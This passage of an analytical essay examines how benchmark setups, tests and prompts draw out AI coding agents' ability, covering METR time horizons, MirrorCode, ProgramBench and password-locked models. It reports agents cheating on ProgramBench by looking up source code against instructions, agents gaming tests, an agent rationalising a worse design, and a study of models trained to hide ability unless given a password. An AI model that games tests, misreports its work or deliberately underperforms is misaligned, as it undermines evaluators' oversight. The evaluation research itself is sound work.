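METR is much less sure of its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 than of its earlier estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

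In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its published horizons, and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new suite that includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal, again citing The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks on this suite that take a person about a working week. That is around 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite.

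The old suite has a ceiling because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, since a larger *h* would always make the results more probable. If it fails only a few of the longest tasks, those failures largely determine the estimate. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and most are much too easy for recent models. When METR enlarged the suite in January, it acknowledged that the suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR 2026). That spring, critics complained about the shortage of long tasks. METR's staff agreed and said that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could accurately measure.

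Adding long tasks is hard. METR's staff told critics that collecting even the existing, incomplete human times had taken several researcher-years. They also said that most jobs of more than 16 hours are not self-contained, so a self-contained task of that length may not resemble real work. Parts of MirrorCode, a set of longer tasks, were already too easy by the time it was ready.

The critics' other main complaint was that the intervals are too wide to separate models that users can easily tell apart. METR's staff answered that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so METR can be more confident about which of two models is better than about either model's horizon.

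This reply matters even more for overhangs, where both horizons belong to the same model. METR calculates an interval by drawing thousands of random samples of tasks and attempts from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each sample. An interval for *r* should be calculated by finding both horizons from each random sample of tasks and taking their ratio. If the same tasks are hard for both setups, most of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out, and the interval for *r* will be much narrower than one worked out from the two separate intervals.

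Near the ceiling, how METR fits the curve also starts to affect the estimates. METR (2026) refitted the results for Opus 4.6 in several reasonable ways. Other curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Even so, a few tasks shifted the estimate by the equivalent of nearly three months of progress at the current pace.

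One of METR's checks shows that improving an agent's results can shorten its 50% horizon, which is a problem for measuring overhang. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, which keeps the predicted success high on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. A harness that only prevented careless mistakes on easy tasks would thus have an *r* of 0.75 and would seem to make the agent worse. The 80% horizon did rise with the improvement, almost doubling to more than two hours.

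This kind of comparison therefore works poorly for models near the ceiling, at least on the old suite. METR has turned to other evidence for some new models. When it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task in which the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

### Whether the human times are right

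METR averages the times of people who finished a task and leaves out those who failed. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after ten. METR records four hours, although a typical professional would evidently need longer. The recorded time therefore understates both the difficulty of the task and the ability of an agent that completes it.

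ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, which raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR has reason to think its times are too long, because the people it hires are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on changes to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

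The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

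An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the measured overhang, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. If contractors are uniformly five times slower than maintainers, using their times makes both setups' horizons five times longer and leaves *r* the same.

Errors that grow with the length of the task do not cancel in *r*. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should. Noise in the longest times makes those tasks look longer than they should. If tasks recorded as four hours do take four hours but those recorded as 16 take only eight, a setup that seems to raise a model's horizon from four hours to 16 has raised it only to eight, and *r* is 2 instead of 4.

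## How specifications and tests bring out ability

An automatic test can keep a coding agent from stopping while its work is still wrong. A failing test shows that the job is unfinished and usually gives a clue to what is wrong, so the agent can keep working for hours or days without anyone reading its code. Two benchmarks from 2026 help show how much this matters, because they set nearly the same job but only one provides tests that the agent can run.

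### One pass through the test-and-repair loop

Suppose somebody asks an agent to rebuild cal, a small Unix program that prints the calendar for any month. The agent can run the original but cannot read its source code. It also has a folder of tests, each with a command and the exact text the original prints for it.

The agent writes a first version using the modern leap-year rule and runs the tests. Most pass, but the one for September 1752 fails. The agent's version starts the month on a Friday and prints all 30 days, while the original starts it on a Tuesday and prints 14 straight after 2. The failure message shows that 11 days are missing, but not why. Britain dropped those days when it switched from the Julian calendar to the Gregorian, a fact that is almost certainly in a large language model's training data. The agent can check this explanation by running the original for February 1700,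 which had 29 days in the Julian calendar but 28 in the Gregorian. The original prints 29. The agent adds the Julian rule for earlier dates and reruns all the tests to confirm the fix and check whether it broke anything else.

The model knew about the calendar change before it started, but it took a failed test to make it use that knowledge.

The agent could also have passed the test by storing the correct text for September 1752 and printing it on request, but that would not have helped with February 1700. Evaluators score the finished program on held-out tests, which the agent never sees, so that a program with stored answers fails.

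The loop can finish only if repairs fix more failures than they introduce. If an agent starts with *N* failing tests, and each repair fixes *f* failures and introduces *g* on average, the number of failures falls by about *f* − *g* per repair, and the agent needs roughly *N*/(*f* − *g*) repairs. With 200 failures and *f* at 0.8, it needs 400 repairs if *g* is 0.3 and 2,000 if *g* is 0.7. If *g* is greater than *f*, further work makes the program worse. Carlini's agents seem to have come close to this point late in the C compiler project, when their new features kept breaking old ones.

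### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode* is a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild 25 real programs without their source code. The programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, developed the benchmark with METR and released it in June 2026.

The agent gets the program's documentation, a copy of the original that it can run but not read, and a set of example tests. It solves a task only if its own program prints exactly the same text as the original on every test, visible or held out. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original developers, some use real-world data, and Epoch AI wrote others with the help of language models. Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of each program's tests. The agent can run the rest any number of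 times, using a tool that scores the current version without ending the session.

According to Epoch AI, the harness is otherwise a basic loop with a command line, a text editor and a way to condense the history when the context window fills up. The agent has no internet access, so it cannot download the source code. Epoch AI also moves the agent's code to a separate environment for scoring, so that it cannot secretly rely on the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

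In the most striking result, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly six to 49 times as long as the agent took. The range is so wide because the engineer's time was estimated, not measured.

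Gotree remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule that every test must pass. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair. The rule is very strict with so many tests, and a program can be useful long before it passes every one. If each test had an independent 99.95% chance of passing, which is about gotree's pass rate, all 2,001 would pass only 37% of the time. One fault often breaks several tests, so real failures tend to come in groups and the true chance of a perfect run would be higher.

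Clark (2026) quotes the overall results in *Import AI 466*. At least one run scored perfectly on 17 of the 25 programs. On four more, the best run passed over 99% of the tests, and on the other four, no run reached that level. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, but also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

That count of 17 includes any success by any model, so individual models did less well. In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

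Reports differ on whether any model solved the largest programs. The Decoder writes that none did, while Clark quotes Epoch AI as saying Opus 4.7 "reimplemented pkl", Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both can be true if the pkl run was nearly perfect, since Epoch AI also describes gotree as successfully reimplemented.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard is harder than the launch version. It leaves out the ten small programs, which every model at launch could rebuild reliably, and tests each of the other 15 in two programming languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. If all ten small programs were among the 17 with a perfect run at launch, only seven of these 15 had one. Scores on the current leaderboard are therefore not comparable with the 56% from launch.

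### How much the budget mattered

MirrorCode allows agents to spend far more than most benchmarks do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the usual limit for software benchmarks at about $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at 4% of the spending it needed. One run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

In the original experiments, each attempt had no time limit and could use a billion tokens, or a different amount for large programs. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. This token limit is nearly five times what Carlini's 16 agents used to build the C compiler, but their run took 19 days.

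Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's preliminary results from an earlier version of the experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree. On harder programs, agents were still making progress when they reached their token limits, and Epoch AI thought that Opus 4.6 would plausibly rebuild pkl with a larger budget. The later success with pkl fits that forecast but doesn't confirm it, because it came from a newer model, Opus 4.7.

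Better models also made a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode, completing only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Opus 4.7 scored 56%, so about 26 percentage points came from a year of progress in models. The older models could have reached the other 30% at the time if they had been given the same tests and budget. To know how much of that 30% was overhang, one would need the same models' scores on the same programs when given only an ordinary short request.

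### Memory of the original programs

MirrorCode's public release includes all but three of its programs, and all the targets are open-source, so a model may have seen their code in training. An agent that partly remembers gotree's source code has an easier job than one working only from the program's behaviour.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped. The successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because the programs models remember best may also be popular, complicated ones that would be hard to rebuild anyway.

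In an experiment on the second benchmark, ProgramBench, agents had to write in a different language from the original, which should make remembered code less useful. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. Memory may therefore help some models more than others, though changing the language can also raise or lower scores for other reasons.

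### ProgramBench, where the agent sees no tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models on a similar job with 200 programs. The programs range from small terminal utilities to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree. As in MirrorCode, the agent has documentation and the original program, which it can run but not read. It has no internet access and must pass every test, but it never sees any of the tests.

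No model solved any of the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. It passed an average of 51% of the tests per program, with averages of 74% on the easy programs and 25% on the hard ones.

The agents almost always stopped with time left. Yang and colleagues allowed up to six hours and 1,000 steps with no limit on cost, and in 98.1% of the runs the agent submitted its program voluntarily. Opus 4.7 never ran out of time or steps, and spent an average of $3.81 per program. Yet across all nine models, the median submission passed 32% of the hidden tests, and the agents got no feedback showing that the rest failed.

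Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right for these runs, but more work might still have helped. They also found only a weak correlation (0.21) between the cost of a run and its score. However, these agents decided for themselves when to stop, and an agent that knew which tests it was failing might have spent additional money much better.

The agents could have written their own tests, because they could run the original program and compare its output with theirs. Some used the original more systematically than others. Claude models alternated between trying it out and writing code, while GPT-5.4 did nearly all its work in the first 30 turns and typically wrote 96% of its final program in a single edit. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), part of an interview series about benchmarks, Yang describes ProgramBench as a test of curiosity,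 because even a good programmer will fail without exploring the original enough.

### Whether ProgramBench is fair

Critics soon argued that nobody could pass ProgramBench, because some of its tests cover behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention. The agent that wrote the tests had access to the source code, so it could find features that the agent being tested had no reason to look for. One critic pointed to the tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. They use one subcommand that finds runs of a repeated letter and another that counts short patterns, and neither appears in the documentation given to the agent being tested.

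Yang and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They argue that the tasks must be solvable because every test checks observable behavior, which the agent can see by running the same command on the original program. They also audited all 200 programs and reported finding no tests of undocumented options or subcommands. If the critic is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case.

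An agent may also be able to observe an answer but have no practical way to find it. For example, a program might have a hidden feature that appears only when somebody types a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an agent that tried a thousand a second would need more than six years to try them all. With a six-hour limit, it would almost certainly never find the feature. Few real features are so well hidden, but the example shows why access to the original program does not by itself make every test fair.

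Some of the other complaints are weaker. One reader found that about 10% of the tests for one program were marked as failed by the original program itself, and took this as a sign of poor quality. But Yang and colleagues exclude such tests from the score. The same reader found a program on which Claude Opus 4.7 passed 2.9% of the tests and the usually weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5%. Each model attempted each program only once, so this gap may be due more to chance than to a flaw in the benchmark.

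Another complaint is that a score of zero means little if skilled people would also score zero. Yang and colleagues did not test any people, but guess that an average program would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. The MirrorCode programs were selected more carefully, yet one software engineer who tried some of them by hand didn't think they had ever got a perfect score. Real programs have bugs, and an exact copy has to reproduce them. The engineer described having to spoil a clean design to make it print the same wrong values as the original.

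ProgramBench also hides a lot of progress by counting a task as solved only if every test passes. A typical program has 770 tests. If each had an independent 99% chance of passing, an agent would solve the task about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed 46% of the time. A model's score could therefore stay near zero while the model improved a great deal, and then rise quickly.

Scores on ProgramBench have started to rise. A week after the launch, GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling letters. It was the first program to be solved, as Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 succeeded at two high effort settings, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. Claude Fable 5.1 later solved 14 of the 200 programs (7%), which put it third among 66 entries in September, according to *Claude Fable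 5.1* (2026), a page by the benchmarking company Vals AI. Yang's optimistic guess in June was that a model would reach 80% in 12 to 18 months.

These gains combine the effects of two changes. Both models were newer than those in the original study and ran at high or maximum effort, whereas Yang and colleagues had used the vendors' default settings.

### How much of the contrast comes from the tests

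Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks on one benchmark and none on the other. Both results come from the same model, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap, but the setups and the tasks both differed.

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25, vetted for fairness | 200, collected largely by agents |
| Original program available to run | Yes | Yes |
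| Tests the agent can run | About two-thirds | None |
| Limits on an attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours, no cost limit |
| Pass mark | Every test | Every test |
| Tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Size does not explain the contrast. ProgramBench rates 28 of its programs as easy, including a terminal clock, and Opus 4.7 failed on all of them. The pass mark doesn't explain it either, since both benchmarks use the same one. Even failed attempts on MirrorCode usually passed at least 90% of the tests, while Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51% on ProgramBench.

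The selection of programs probably explains part of the difference. A lot of the work on MirrorCode went into removing programs that seemed unfair, whereas ProgramBench deliberately allowed any repeatable behaviour to be tested. ProgramBench also includes many interactive programs that fill the whole terminal screen, while MirrorCode checks only printed text.

The visible tests probably explain much of the rest, because they give the agent feedback, which keeps it working, and show it which behaviour matters. A visible test that used one of seqtk's undocumented subcommands would have revealed that the subcommand existed. The fairness complaint is therefore partly about the setup, and showing the agent some of the tests would answer much of it.

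The effect of the larger budget is hard to separate from that of the tests, because the tests gave the agent a reason to use it. Opus 4.7 stopped after spending an average of $3.81 on ProgramBench, so a higher limit alone would have changed little. With tests to satisfy, it spent $251 and 14 hours on gotree, which would have exceeded ProgramBench's six-hour limit.

To separate these explanations, someone could run the same model twice on the same ProgramBench programs, once with two-thirds of the tests visible and once with none, and score both runs on the remaining third. Yang and colleagues tried changing the programming language and allowing internet access, but they did not try this. Without this experiment, the 56-point difference between the benchmarks can't be treated as a measurement of overhang.

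The internet experiment showed why such a benchmark needs strict controls. With web access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to cheat on 36% of the programs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, mostly by looking up the source code, although the instructions forbade it. Nine language models judged whether cheating had occurred, and their verdicts on the stronger models differed for 40% to 57% of the programs. Blocking the internet removed the easiest shortcut, but agents may still find unintended ways to pass the tests. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming the benchmark even without internet access.

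MirrorCode's results also apply only partly to everyday work. One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most of MirrorCode's programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can build one at a time with little thought for the overall design. The reader considered 56% a poor result under such ideal conditions. This is a fair criticism of treating MirrorCode as a measure of software engineering in general. But work that splits into small, separately testable pieces is common, and the loop should help most there. Similarly, Carlini's agents got stuck only when they had to compile Linux, which gave them one enormous test instead of many small ones.

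Good tests also take work. MirrorCode can use test suites that the original developers built over years, and anyone replacing or translating an existing program may be able to do the same. For a new product, somebody first has to decide what it should do in hundreds of situations. If writing the tests takes a week, that week should be counted in the time the better setup requires.

### Proofs that a computer can check

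Even 2,001 tests cover only a tiny share of the inputs gotree could receive, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. A proof assistant is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. If a step fails, the proof assistant reports what remains to be proved, and this message serves the same purpose as a failing test.

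One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof for human readers in 1995, so an agent asked for a computer-checked version would start with a theorem already known to be true. It would have to write a proof detailed enough for a computer to check every step.

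Formal proof suits large teams of agents because a long argument divides into smaller statements, or lemmas. Once the team agrees on a lemma's statement, one agent can prove it while others use it, and the proof assistant checks that the pieces fit together. Held-out tests are unnecessary because the proof assistant would reject a proof that works only for stored examples.

The formal statement itself can still be wrong. If somebody leaves out the word "positive" when translating Fermat's theorem into the formal language, the statement is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ for every power *n*, and no agent can prove it. If somebody instead adds a condition that no number can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and an agent can prove it in a line or two. A person therefore still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. For Fermat's theorem, that involves reading a very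 short statement and the definitions it uses, which is far easier than checking the whole proof.

### When nobody can specify the answer

The loop should help much less when an agent can measure success but has no description of what to build, such as when somebody asks it to invent a better method for training AI systems.

An experiment can show that a new training method is no better than the old one, but this is much less helpful than a failed test for September 1752, because the agent can't tell from the result which part of the idea is wrong or whether a different idea would work better. Each attempt may also take a lot of computing, so the agent gets fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. A numerical score is therefore not enough to recreate the conditions of MirrorCode, where the agent can run the original program at any time to get the right answer.

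An agent's report may also overstate what the agent achieved. On a well-specified task, an outside test would reveal this, but in open-ended research a person has to read the report and examine the experiments.

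## What agents do by default and what they do when directed

A model's ability is what it achieves when given an exact target, as in a benchmark like MirrorCode. Its default behaviour is what it does with an ordinary request, which leaves it to work out how much the user wants done, when to ask a question and when to stop.

In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator. A user who wanted a short script would be annoyed to also get a test suite, a crash reporter and telemetry, but someone about to release the calculator to the public would be negligent to leave out the tests. A senior engineer works out from context how much is needed, whereas a helpful assistant's first duty is to follow the user's instructions.

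Telling an agent to act like a senior engineer may not be enough, because it would still lack the context that such an engineer gets from reading documents and talking to colleagues. Users also might not want it to act fully like one. As ezyang notes, people would find it odd if a coding agent began by asking about the company's priorities for the half-year. Default behaviour therefore partly reflects what users want, and a modest result on an ordinary request isn't enough to tell whether the model could have done more.

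### Habits that hide ability

Some agents stop far too early. Lynch gave one a long task before going to bed. After two minutes it asked what to name a git branch (a separate line of changes to the project), then waited all night for an answer without starting the task. Almost any name would have worked. The agent probably would have started if Lynch had told it to settle such details itself.

METR reported related behavior in February 2026, after comparing Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses and finding no significant difference. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of the fully automated runs with a short report to a user, for example offering to commit its changes to git. This is polite in ordinary use, but nobody can accept the offer in an unattended run, so any necessary work the agent offers to do stays undone. METR guesses that extra prompting not to give up early would make agents moderately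 better.

METR also saw Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, stick to a poor plan. In one run the model wrote a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may dislike unticking items on a list. Claude Code's instructions encourage to-do lists to keep the agent organised on long tasks, but the list may have made it harder for the agent to change course.

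Agents also neglect to check their work. In several runs of one METR task, Opus 4.5 used most of its limited queries in a script that never printed the results, so it learned nothing from them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how unchecked damage builds up when agents carry out 20 consecutive requests on the same code. Among the runs that reached the end, the models passed the tests for the last request 84% to 94% of the time. But 29% to 55% of those runs also had a failing test from an earlier request or from the original program, which a user who looked only at the newest feature would have missed.

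The last habit is doing independent jobs one at a time. Besides the ten subtasks that OpenCode did in sequence, Lynch describes Claude Code waiting several minutes for tests to finish before drafting the message describing the change, which it could have done while the tests ran. Ten independent subtasks that take six minutes each would take an hour in sequence but six minutes in parallel. The saving is smaller when the subtasks depend on each other or the agents overwrite one another's work, as Carlini's did.

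These examples show that the habits exist, but not how common they are or how much they hurt results. METR found some of its examples by reading runs that had gone much worse than expected, and Lynch was listing complaints. Measuring a habit's effect requires running the same tasks again with different instructions.

### What a complete request is worth

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and complete requests most directly. It found that 88% of 718 requests developers had typed to coding agents stated only the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the task descriptions in two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, were that sparse.

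Kim and colleagues then took 381 tasks from the two benchmarks and used a language model to split each description into parts, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. They made short requests for the same tasks by leaving out some parts and rewording the rest in a casual style, and they kept the same tests. Requests that were vague to begin with would not have worked because, as *Ambig-SWE* (2025) points out, they have no complete version to compare against.

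All seven models solved fewer tasks from the short requests. The average drop was 6.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.0 to 8.0. Each model ran three times in each condition. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

A second experiment, with four of the models, showed which parts mattered. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered scores by 8 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. Removing the reproduction steps, system details and miscellaneous information lowered scores by 1.8 points altogether, which could be chance. Perhaps agents can reproduce most bugs without help. For new features, the addition that helped was the reason for wanting the feature. It raised scores by 3.4 points on average, though only one model's gain was clear by itself. Casual wording made no consistent difference.

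The instruction "The server crashes on empty input, fix it" doesn't specify whether the server should return an error, return an empty result or ignore the request, and the hidden tests accept only some of these. An agent can make a sensible choice and still fail, which doesn't show that it lacks programming ability. The extra sentence that lets it pass mainly removes the ambiguity. The 8-point difference is therefore a fair measure of what users lose by leaving the sentence out, but it overstates the agents' unused ability. Kim and colleagues also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might guess the intended behavior more often.

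In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents build whole projects and can question a simulated user. They recovered only part of the lost performance when they had additional information about the requirements.

### Instruction files and skill files

Many developers try to direct agents with a file of standing instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the prompt. The file typically describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

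*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written instructions for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md. These files raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Files that the agents wrote themselves lowered the share by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Both drops were also within the range of chance, but the agent-written files raised the cost by 20% or more.

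The agents followed the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but their success rate didn't measurably rise, so correcting a bad habit does not guarantee a better result. The files may have added little because Gloaguen and colleagues gave every agent a detailed task description that included the expected behaviour. They might help more with one-line requests.

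*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. With a context file, Claude Code's pass rate went from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study was too small to settle much, since Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. One file, which included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, seemed to save time. With it, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This difference comes from only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

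A skill file is more specialised. It explains how to do one kind of job, sometimes with scripts or templates, and the agent loads it when a task needs it. Two studies from 2026 reached very different results on how much skill files help.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills chosen by experts for each task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 16 software engineering tasks, they raised it from 37.6% to 49.2%, one of the smallest gains among the eight fields. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help least where models already know the work well. Short skills helped much more than exhaustive ones, which added only 0.7 points.

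In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks to suit each of 98 public software engineering skills. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two did statistically significant harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so the six effects may not all be real.

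The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill for managing configuration settings. It led agents to use the library the tasks required, whereas in half of the runs without the skill, agents never added the library and wrote their own replacement. The largest loss, 17.0 points, came from a skill for a style of Python programming. Agents copied its templates even when the task required something else, for example by putting files in the wrong place.

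Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from how they chose their tasks. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average describes tasks where skills matter, not what a developer would gain by installing skills and working as usual. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark design, makes the related criticism that most evidence comes from runs in which somebody has already picked the right skill, while a working agent has to choose from the skills its user has installed. Han and colleagues also picked the right skill each time, but still found almost no average benefit.

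### Prompts that would suit any task

A general instruction sometimes barely improves an agent's results, though it should help on many tasks if only a bad habit stands between the agent and a correct result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and 81.4% with a brief prompt asking for more tool use and careful handling of edge cases, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the prompt gained about three of the 96 or so that the model had failed. Two identical runs could easily differ by that much.

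Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, got more from a less obvious instruction. They found that agents often think of a correct design and then persuade themselves to use a worse one. In one task, an agent had to write a function that repairs the faulty fields of a record without changing the good ones. It first considered applying new data only to the faulty fields, which was correct. It then chose a design that could overwrite good fields, calling this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program failed two of 69 tests, even though the agent had shown that it could find the right design.

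The method interrupts the agent just before it writes code. A message written as if from the task's maintainers says they may revise the description and asks where the agent has decided to handle a requirement differently, and why. After the agent lists these decisions, further messages tell it that the description will not change and ask it to check each decision against the text. The messages are the same for every task, except where they repeat the task description. In the example, the agent returned to its first idea and passed all 69 tests.

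On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, the method raised the pass rate by an average of 5.1 points across three models. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. On 51 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the average gain across five models was 7.1 points, or between three and four tasks per model.

Asking the agent to review its plan for mistakes gained one task out of 113, compared with seven for the full method. Asking directly about departures from the description, without the story about the maintainers, gained none. Wang and Zhang argue that an agent that has accepted a compromise doesn't treat it as a mistake, so it doesn't report the compromise when asked directly but does when asked to advise on the wording of the task. These comparisons use single runs, and pass rates varied by about three points from run to run, so the exact ranking is uncertain.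 The results still cast some doubt on the common advice to tell an agent to check its own work.

The method also raised the cost of GPT-5.6-Luna's runs from 64 to 90 cents per task. The extra spending probably doesn't explain the gain, because having the model repeatedly criticise and revise its work cost $2.02 per task and gained only two points.

### Password-locked models

In all of these studies, nobody knows the best score the model could have reached, so a prompt that adds five points might have uncovered nearly all of the hidden ability or a tenth of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding an ability themselves. They were concerned that safety tests might miss a dangerous ability.

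For the programming experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to solve problems as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone who tested the model with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it could hardly program, but the researchers could measure its true level by including the password.

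They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. On tasks with long answers, such as programs, a single good worked example often recovered most of the lost performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took several hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

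Recovery was incomplete when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked model surpassed the weaker one but stayed below its own known maximum, however many examples were used. Without any good examples, rewarding the model for correct answers still recovered most of the ability if its initial attempts were good enough. The method is therefore least reliable when a model's abilities exceed those of the people testing it, because nobody can then write good examples.

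*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) later compared training with prompting as ways to recover hidden ability. Well-chosen prompts could recover it on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on a set of models the researchers had built to be harder to unlock.

Overhang is defined here for a fixed model, so it doesn't include ability recovered by fine-tuning, which changes the model. Most users of commercial agents can change only the setup anyway. The locked models were also deliberately trained to imitate bad programmers, which is a different problem from stopping to ask about a branch name. The fact that they were easy to unlock doesn't show that ordinary habits are equally easy to change.

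### Whether the gain belongs to the human

A sceptic can object that a detailed specification contains part of the solution, so any gain from it should be credited to the person who wrote it. This is clearly right in the extreme case where a user pastes the finished program into the request, because any model that can copy text will then pass every test and seem to have an enormous overhang.

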